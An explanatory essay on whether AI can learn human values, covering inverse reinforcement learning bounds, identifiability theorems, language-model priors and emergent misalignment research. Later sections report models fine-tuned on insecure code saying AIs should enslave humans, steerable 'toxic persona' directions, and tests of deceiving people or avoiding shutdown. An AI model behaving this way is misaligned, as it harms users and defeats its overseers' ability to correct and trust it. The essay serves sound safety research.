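The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution routed human motivation through a small number of channels, like those in Byrnes's steering subsystem. The author calculates that a machine would need at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn values that varied along 1,000 independent dimensions, and considers that hopeless. With ten dimensions, it would need about 1/200 as many.

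The calculation uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Their algorithm finds a way of acting whose total reward is at most ε below the expert's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is

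m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ),

where γ is a discount factor that determines how far ahead rewards count. The post sets γ at 0.99, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, which does give about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten.

But Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail. The post also takes an ε of 0.1 to mean a 10% shortfall, but ε in the formula is an absolute amount of total reward. With γ at 0.99, the total can be as high as 100, so 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. For a 10% shortfall, ε should be 10, which reduces the number of demonstrations for 1,000 features from 21 billion to 2.1 million.

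Even the advantage of having few dimensions mostly disappears in a later analysis by Syed and Schapire. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* proves a similar guarantee in which the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. The learner has to estimate how much of each feature the expert obtains. Because the weights add up to 1, an error of at most 0.01 in every estimate changes the total by at most 0.01, whether there are ten features or a thousand. More features only make it more likely that at least one estimate will be badly off, and a modest amount of extra data prevents that. Syed and Schapire believe the same reasoning applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

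| Demonstrations that are enough (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, shortfall of 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, shortfall of 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, shortfall of 10% | 10,800 | 19,100 | 1.8 |

The last row leaves out some smaller approximation errors. Real learners may need far fewer demonstrations than any of these figures. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent navigated a grid described by 64 features. Their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for a 10% shortfall, but a handful brought the agent close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for the program to imitate each of five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible.

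None of this shows that human values are easy to learn. The researchers supplied the features in these experiments, such as which lane a car is in. The algorithm also only has to perform about as well as the expert in the same environment, and it can do that with the wrong weights, so it doesn't have to discover what the expert values. Values might therefore have very few dimensions and still be hard to learn, if nobody could say what the dimensions were.

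A commenter on the post made a related point about language models. A single direction in a model's internal activity can represent how good or bad something is, and a model may also have a single direction for "elephant". But sending an alien one number would not explain elephants to it, because the number is useful only to a system that already knows what an elephant is. The author accepted that each dimension could take a long time to describe, though not arbitrarily long.

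The post suggests testing the theory by asking people to make many comparisons that involve values and seeing how quickly a system learns to predict their remaining answers. If there are about ten dimensions, improvement should slow after roughly 150 comparisons. The result would be worth knowing, but it would mainly measure how people differ. A system that already understood people might need only ten numbers to distinguish your values from your neighbour's, because it would know what you have in common. A system without that knowledge would have to learn the shared part too, and the test would not show how large that part is.

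## Why behaviour and simplicity do not reveal values

A learner can often make up for a poor prior with more data. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what would happen if the data were complete. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought that researchers had made very little progress on the general case of this problem.

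People's mistakes make it hard to infer their values from their behaviour. Suppose the table shows that a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may enjoy the suspense, or he may have misjudged his chances of winning. An AI that only had to imitate him could ignore the difference. An AI meant to help him do better has to know which of his actions serve his goals and which are mistakes, and the table doesn't show this. This is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". He thinks a crude model is good enough for driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

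### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the table can't settle the matter. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which is the process that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes everything about how the person decides, such as forgetfulness, bad habits and overconfidence. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

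p(R) = π.

The AI can observe π at most, and has to work out both p and R from it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. For example, suppose Maria always picks tea when a waiter offers her tea or coffee. She might love coffee and have a planner that outputs "tea" whatever she wants.

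Counting the possibilities shows how little Maria's choice of tea reveals. Suppose she prefers tea, prefers coffee, or doesn't care. A planner assigns a drink, tea or coffee, to each case, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 combinations of a planner and a preference. Her choice of tea rules out 12 of them. In the 12 that remain, she prefers tea in four, prefers coffee in four and doesn't care in four. An AI that gave all the combinations equal weight would be no closer to knowing what she wants. Watching her in more situations would not help, because an unrestricted planner can do anything in those situations too.

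### What an AI could lose

Regret is how far an AI's score falls short of the best score it could have achieved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a theorem about agents that see a possibly corrupted version of the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an AI that sees only imperfect human behaviour. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

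To see why, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable score, M, and the worst, m. Suppose the AI's actions score v under R. If R is correct, the AI's regret is M − v. If −R is correct, the best achievable score is −m and the AI scores −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

Suppose an AI pours Maria's drinks, and one drink scores 1 and the other −1. If the AI always pours tea, its regret is 0 or 2, depending on which drink she prefers. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever she prefers, and no other method has a better worst case. A sensible AI that thinks Maria probably likes tea should still pour tea, but that belief depends on an assumption about how her choices relate to her wants.

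### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Learners usually escape results like this by preferring simple hypotheses, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help here. They construct three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly and that hardly anyone would accept. For Maria, they are:

| What Maria wants | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How she chooses |
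|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | By a fixed rule: tea |
| To do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| To avoid doing what she does | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |

An AI that tried to serve Maria would act very differently in each case. If she wants nothing, the AI has no reason to prefer one outcome over another. If she wants exactly what she does, all her mistakes are part of her goal, and the AI should help her repeat them. If she hates what she does, the AI should take away her tea.

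These explanations are also very short. Any planner and reward function that fit Maria's behaviour can generate it, with a brief instruction to run one on the other. So the shortest description of her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of it:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of a few simple instructions. In the other direction, someone who already has a program for π can turn it into any of the three bad explanations by adding a few instructions. "Do π, and want nothing" is hardly longer than "do π". The bad explanations are therefore at most about 2c bits longer than the shortest explanation there could be.

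If a sensible account of Maria's wants and weaknesses were 100 bits longer than one of these bad explanations, a prior that halved the weight for each extra bit would give the bad explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Further observation could never change that ratio, because both accounts predict everything she does.

Even a sensible account has a twin that reverses it. Define −p as the planner that takes a reward function, flips its sign and hands it to p. Then

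(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two minus signs cancel. A father who wants his children to be safe and is fairly good at protecting them behaves exactly like a father who wants them hurt and is hopeless at hurting them. The two descriptions differ by little more than a pair of minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes them, although an AI that served the second would do the worst thing possible by the standards of the first.

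### How much of this is proved

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so the result about simplicity does too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number. They leave how short these programs must be to intuition, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

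Given such a language, they prove that the three bad explanations are among the simplest and that the reversed account is about as simple as the original. They only conjecture, informally, that the sensible account is much more complex than these. One argument for this is that a full account of human error would need a great deal of detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to state the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. They also argue that people's judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so any particular account includes many choices that behaviour does not determine.

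These arguments are weaker than the proofs. The sensible account may be very long, but the shortest program that produces human behaviour may be very long too. If brains contain something like wants and a process that acts on them, the shortest program might contain both, and the sensible account might be the simplest. Even then, it would be only a few bits shorter than the worst alternatives, and more data could not widen the gap.

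Physics has a similar ambiguity. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could always replace a good theory with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. This does not make physics hopeless, because both theories predict the same events, which is often all a physicist needs. But an AI that serves people has to pursue their reward function and improve on their planner, so it matters how their behaviour is divided between the two.

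Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for slow programs doesn't remove the explanation on which Maria wants nothing, because it takes about as long to run as her behaviour does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but it would still allow one on which Maria wants nothing on some occasions and wants exactly what she does on the others. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the sensible account to be simpler than such mixtures.

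### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

They conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be deduced from observation alone. One such assumption is that paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't. They compare this with Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". The AI's prior therefore has to give suitable weights to possible planners as well as possible reward functions.

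Looking inside someone's head can reveal their values only if somebody knows what the parts stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting as if he had them. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program and we knew what its parts stood for, its code might reveal which explanation was right, since one version would estimate the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But neurons do not come with labels such as "my chance of winning".

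The choice of explanation also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows someone a misleading advert and they buy the product. The sale fits both the explanation that they wanted it and the explanation that the advert overrode their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI unsure which is right might maximise its expected score by deliberately overriding people's judgment. If it assigned even a small probability to the theory that people want whatever they end up pursuing, it could gain by making them pursue something very easy to get.

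### Assuming people are roughly rational

We can rule out the possibility that Maria hates tea and always picks it by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Researchers often use a version of this assumption called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the option's value to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option.

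Under this assumption, people's mistakes become useful evidence. Suppose someone picks tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%. With β equal to 1, she values tea more than coffee by ln 2, or 0.69, and coffee more than juice by ln 3, or 1.10. She should therefore prefer a guaranteed coffee to a coin toss between tea and juice, because coffee is worth 0.69 less than tea and the coin toss is worth 0.90 less. If she had picked tea every time, an observer would have learned only that it was her favourite, not how she ranked the other two.

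In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what different kinds of data reveal when the supply is unlimited. Someone who always acts optimally reveals which courses of action are best, but generally not how the rest compare. A Boltzmann-rational person, who makes random errors but chooses better options more often, reveals how every course of action ranks in the environment where the AI observed them. Comparisons made with this kind of random error also reveal more than flawless ones, because how often people err shows how strongly they prefer one thing to another.

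Other biases can also help an observer learn what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can learn where it is, but only if they know that the person is an optimist.

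What an AI learns in one environment may not hold in another. Suppose a woman's bus is on time on half of all days, and the journey is worth 10 to her when the bus is on time and 0 when it is late. The journey is worth 5 on average, and it would still be worth 5 if the two values were swapped, so we can't tell from her decision to take the bus whether she likes punctual buses or late ones. If 90% of buses start running on time, the journey is worth 9 on average with the original values and 1 with the swapped ones.

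Very small changes can have the same effect if the rewards are extreme. If a punctual bus were worth 1,005 and a late one −995, the average would again be 5, but it would rise to 25 if the proportion of punctual buses rose from 50% to 51%. Larger rewards could make the jump arbitrarily large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for this reason, no amount of behaviour in one environment can guarantee a good reward function for another, even if the two environments are almost the same.

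These are worst cases. Hardly anybody would think a woman was risking −995 every morning to catch a bus, so a prior that made such values unlikely would remove the most alarming examples. An AI could also watch her in several environments. If she makes a special effort to catch the punctual bus, she probably doesn't enjoy being late. But more environments help only if the AI assumes that she chooses sensibly, so they don't help with the original problem, in which her planner could be anything.

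Skalse and Abate show that an AI that assumes people are perfectly rational has no guarantee of finding the right reward function if they depart from perfect rationality in any way. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead allows for some mistakes, but it treats them as random, so the AI can misread systematic ones such as procrastination.

### Learning how people err

Another reply is to let the AI learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewarding squares. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some took too many risks or too few, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. A neural network had to learn how each planned and then infer where the rewards were.

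In one version, the researchers gave the network the simulated people's goals in 7,000 tasks, so it could learn their biases there and then infer their goals in another 1,000. In another, they gave it none of the goals, but first trained it to plan like a perfectly rational person and then adjusted it to fit the simulated people's behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

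| What the network assumed or learned | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Biases learned from a near-rational start | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without known goals or a rational starting point, the network learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted their behaviour better than the other versions did, so an engineer who chose a network by its predictions would have picked the one that was worst at learning their goals. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version with a near-rational start. It also earned the same 2.6% whichever simulated person it was trained on, which suggests that everything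 it had learned was in the planner, as in the explanation of Maria in which she wants nothing.

The two successful methods work because they include normative assumptions. Someone must either specify what people want in the training tasks or assume that they are close to rational. Both methods also assume that a person has the same biases in similar tasks, which may be false outside a simulation. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the neural network trained on known goals recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues found that the loss from replacing the exact planner with a network outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but they expected it to shrink as networks got better at planning.

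### What people assume about one another

People manage to interpret each other every day. If a friend locks herself out, you conclude that she made a mistake, not that she wanted to be outside. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about one another that did not come from observation and a preference for simplicity alone. An AI that acquired those assumptions might interpret people as well as they interpret each other.

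It is unclear how many of these assumptions someone would have to spell out. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples are enough. Once an AI knew that one case was a bias and another a preference, it could interpret what psychologists and novelists have written about human motives and learn the rest from them. Without those examples, a psychology paper is only more behaviour to the AI, which could predict the psychologist's words without treating them as information about anyone's mistakes.

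In Armstrong's pessimistic version, biases and preferences are so entangled that a few labelled examples would not teach an AI to tell them apart. Paying more for wine after seeing a high number looks very much like having a taste for wine at that moment, and moral ideas about purity seem to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An AI might then sort the labelled examples correctly but fail on new kinds of case. More intelligence would not help, because the categories would be unclear.

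A commenter on the essay, Sammy Martin, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who spends the evening scrolling on their phone may say the next morning that they should have gone to bed. If the same wants produce both the action and the judgment, the difference between them must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions an AI needs, but it would still need a few. A man who praises charity but never gives may be weak-willed, or he may only want people to think well of him, and the gap between his words and his actions is the same in both cases.

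### Outcomes nobody has reacted to

Even an AI with the right account of human error would have seen people react to only a small fraction of what could happen. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had a chance to show it. The problem grows with the AI's power to bring about new outcomes. Statistical patterns can predict which new songs a listener will like, but there are no earlier cases from which to learn how people would value an unprecedented catastrophe.

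De Font-Reaulx replies that people want most things because of their effects on other things they want. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. An AI could reason in the same way from values it already knew to values it had never observed. The value of an outcome o would be

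V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's expected effects on other valued outcomes,

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Suppose Miriam would give up 100 units of value to avoid flu, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she has no other feelings about being vaccinated, it is worth 6 units to her. An AI that recorded only a high score for "vaccinated" might offer her the injection again after she had become immune. One that understood her reason would not, and might suggest that she avoid a colleague with a fever.

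This is a real advance on treating every preference as a separate fact, but de Font-Reaulx goes too far in concluding from it that human values are not irreducibly complex. His method shortens the list of things people want as a means to something else, but Frankena's list contained things that people seem to want for their own sake, and the formula needs a value of r for each of those. The method also depends on knowing what people believe. Miriam may have had the injection because her employer required it, in which case we can infer little from it about how much she minds flu.

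De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone's beliefs are false. If a man wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, the AI could help him get cigarettes, or it could act on what he would want if he knew the risks. The AI can't tell which it should do from watching him buy cigarettes.

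## Pretrained language models as a source of the prior

An AI could learn more about smokers by reading than by watching a man buy cigarettes. People have written a great deal about smoking, including doctors' warnings, tobacco adverts and messages from smokers who keep trying to quit. Language models learn to predict text like this in pretraining, so they may begin later training with much of the prior about human values that nobody knew how to write down.

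Suppose a story describes Anna finding her sister's diary open on the bed, and the next sentence begins "Feeling guilty, she". A reader who knows that people expect diaries to stay private can guess that Anna will close it, or that she has already read some of it. A model that has learned this expectation will predict the next words better than one that has learned only grammar. Knowing what people value also helps a model predict advice columns, court judgments and restaurant reviews. Pretraining adjusts a model towards better predictions, so it pushes the model to represent what people want, praise and condemn.

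Developers might then train the model on several thousand examples of good replies. To fit them, training could build a new rule from scratch or strengthen something the model already represents, such as how a considerate person would answer. Strengthening usually takes smaller changes to the network, so it is the more likely result. In the earlier terms, pretraining supplies a world model w, and later training only has to add the K(values|w) bits that pick out the right concept. Many rules fit the examples, and the network's starting weights affect which one it learns, so they work like a prior even though neural networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule.

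### Alignment by default

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He distinguished between a model that contains human values and one in which somebody can identify them. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, since it would predict everything the person did. But nothing in it would mark which patterns of molecules were the values, so somebody would have to find them before using them as a goal.

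Neural networks trained only to predict often have a simple internal representation of trees, sometimes a single artificial neuron, even though a molecular simulation of a forest has no item called "tree". Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, which is a summary of the information about something that makes a difference far away. Whether a tree is an oak may matter to someone on the next hill, but the position of each of its cells does not. No practical system can track every molecule, so different systems should arrive at similar summaries. Wentworth thought "human" was a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

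Developers would still have to get an AI to use that representation, and any data they collected about what people want would be only a proxy. For example, people who rate answers sometimes approve of one that sounds right but isn't. A system that learned to predict the raters exactly would also learn their mistakes. Wentworth suggested that poor data might help. If the ratings are good enough to point to the concept of human values the system already has, but too noisy to reveal how the raters go wrong, the system may do best by using that concept. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

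He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if the simple representation was there. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Developers would also need to be able to try several training objectives and keep the ones that seemed to work, without anything going irreversibly wrong. The failure he most expected was deception, which need not be deliberate, because developers who keep whichever system looks best will tend to select for looking good.

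These figures are guesses, but estimating the two steps separately was useful. Researchers can now test fairly directly whether models represent human values, but it is much harder to test whether training has made a model act on that representation or on a good imitation of it.

### Predicting people's judgments

Language models now predict ordinary social judgments very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the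 averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the people gave their own ratings. If half a group rates something 4 and the other half rates it 8, everybody is two points from the average without having misunderstood anything. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are mostly reports of a shared norm, which is more convincing for belching in church than for kissing at the movies. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so checking one model's judgment against another's would miss some of them. GPT-4.5, for example, rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4.

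Models are worse at matching people's moral judgments when a small change of wording matters. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), they matched people on 30 moral scenarios close to text they had probably learned from. But people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely treated the two as equally moral.

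Changes that should not matter can also alter the models' answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in several ways that kept the moral conflict the same, and collected 129,156 judgments from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5%, which is little more than random variation would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time on identical text.

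Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers varied where the instructions appeared, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Most of the instability was in ambiguous cases, and people might also judge a story differently depending on who tells it. Even so, the results make it hard to learn a model's moral views from a single question. A developer who trains a model to act on its own judgment of a dilemma would have to choose among several judgments.

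### Whose values the text contains

A model learns most about the people who wrote most of its training text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) used two questionnaires to compare ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones with people in both countries. The first, answered by 517 Chinese and 515 American people, covered moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness. The second, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people, asked whether 19 things, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. On both questionnaires, the Chinese companies' models, like the American ones, answered more like the Americans than the Chinese.

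On the second questionnaire, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap slightly. The first questionnaire may exaggerate the skew toward Americans, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But all 20 models were more skewed than those averages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that models' moral judgments also shift with the language of the question, in ways that only partly follow known cultural patterns. Translating a question into Chinese is therefore not a reliable way to get the answer a Chinese person would typically give.

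More text from more places could reduce this skew, but it would not close the gap between what people write and what they would endorse on reflection. A model pretrained on everything published by 1800 would learn to predict many confident defences of slavery, along with the arguments against it. Better values would therefore be present in some form, but good prediction alone would give no reason to prefer them. This gap is also part of a dispute between Matthew Barnett and Yudkowsky over how much a model's grasp of human values is worth.

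Pretraining supplies an informative prior about what people, especially Americans, will say about familiar situations. That prior may not be as good for unfamiliar situations, where an AI's mistakes could do the most harm.

### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that later training selects concepts from pretraining comes from models that learned to behave badly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report an effect they first described in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave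 humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On a chosen set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach people about security.

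Both results make sense if fine-tuning selects among characters that the model learned from human writing. An assistant that puts security holes in a user's program might be malicious, or it might be kind and honest about everything except code. The 6,000 examples fit both, but stories contain many villains and hardly any characters of the second kind, so the malicious character has a much higher prior probability. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so examples that include such a request give the model no reason to change character.

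Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant. They produced it again by training on lists of numbers that an "evil" model had written, which often included 666 and 911. Misaligned answers were more common when the question's format resembled that of the training examples, which suggests that the change of character was broad but still depended partly on context.

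A few examples may be enough to undo emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 batches of four examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Such a fast recovery is easier to explain if the model still has both good and bad characters and training only changes which one it plays than if training has to build good conduct from scratch.

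### Looking for the character inside the model

A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of changes to that list. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million directions, they picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most in misaligned models. They then added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these from the activity of misaligned models made the models behave better.

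The most powerful feature was active on text by or about morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several of the others were related to sarcasm. The toxic persona could also serve as a warning of misalignment, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in tests.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of study in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned. Without that fine-tuning, strengthening a single pattern in the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned. Weakening a pattern in a misaligned model could reduce the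 share of misaligned answers to about 1%. These results come from the patterns that worked, and only a fifth of the patterns that looked promising caused misalignment, though patterns picked at random almost never did.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful patterns. They used an open collection because the models' real pretraining text is secret. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and the pursuit of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains seems to give a model the concept of a villain, but making the assistant act like one may require examples in which the assistant is the speaker, or something particular to text written by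 a model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. We would expect this if pretraining had already determined which topics a bad character would behave worst on, but other explanations are possible.

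The evidence does not support a single internal control for whether a model behaves well or badly. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona led to more illegal advice but not more factual errors, though a sarcasm pattern could produce them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B whose share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice, while its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. Steering the model along a direction for honesty raised that score to 75–79%, above its original level, but 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned.

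### A short pointer to a long concept

Results like these started an argument in the comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, which claims that values are learnable because they vary along few dimensions. One commenter took emergent misalignment as further evidence for this, because models seem to have a general concept of evil, controlled by one or a few directions, that covers bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler. The commenter suggested that, if so, a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space. There might even be an "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many ways makes it good in others.

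The post cites two studies of preference data. Both use principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the data by how much the data vary along them. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* breaks preferences down into 2,048 components. Among the first 100, most of those that performed well came before number 40. *Alignment is Localized* reports that four components, which account for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training.

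The reply was the earlier comparison with elephants, that a direction helps only a system that already has the concept. Similarly, a ten-character shelf mark is enough to find *War and Peace* in a library that has the book, but the novel itself is far longer than ten characters.

Numbering 2.1 million patterns takes 21 bits, so somebody who already has GPT-4o and the autoencoder can identify the toxic persona with 21 bits. Without an autoencoder, the pointer can be a direction, which in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The whole model takes up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, roughly a million times as much. The size of the pointer limits K(values|model), the complexity of the values given the model, but the reply was about K(values), their complexity without it.

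The first commenter accepted much of this, and proposed that a model's conception of goodness lies in the weights that the direction acts on. Since an 8-gigabyte model also has to store all its other knowledge, a decent approximation of goodness must fit into less than 8 gigabytes. This upper limit is fair but very loose, because it would allow values millions of times longer than the 1,000 bytes in Arbital's example. The commenter still expected fewer than ten components to explain most of how people rank actions as better or worse.

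That guess could be right even if values aren't simple. The components in the preference studies come from the internal activity of models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Preference data also mostly compare chatbot answers, so they may miss values that such answers don't involve. Another participant in the discussion thought human values were not particularly simple, but small enough to leave some spare capacity in a human brain.

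The short pointer still helps someone training an AI. At the earlier estimate of about half a bit per answer, 21 bits would take around 40 well-chosen answers. But a pointer to a bad character is just as short as a pointer to a good one, which is why training on a few thousand lines of bad code can do so much damage. And the pointer can only select a concept the model already has. If the model's concept of goodness is unduly American, or changes with the wording of a question, training that selects it perfectly will select those faults too.

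### Changing what a model reads

If pretraining supplies the prior, developers should be able to improve it by changing the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They removed most text about AI for one model. For two others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of which involved something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503.

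| What the model read | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
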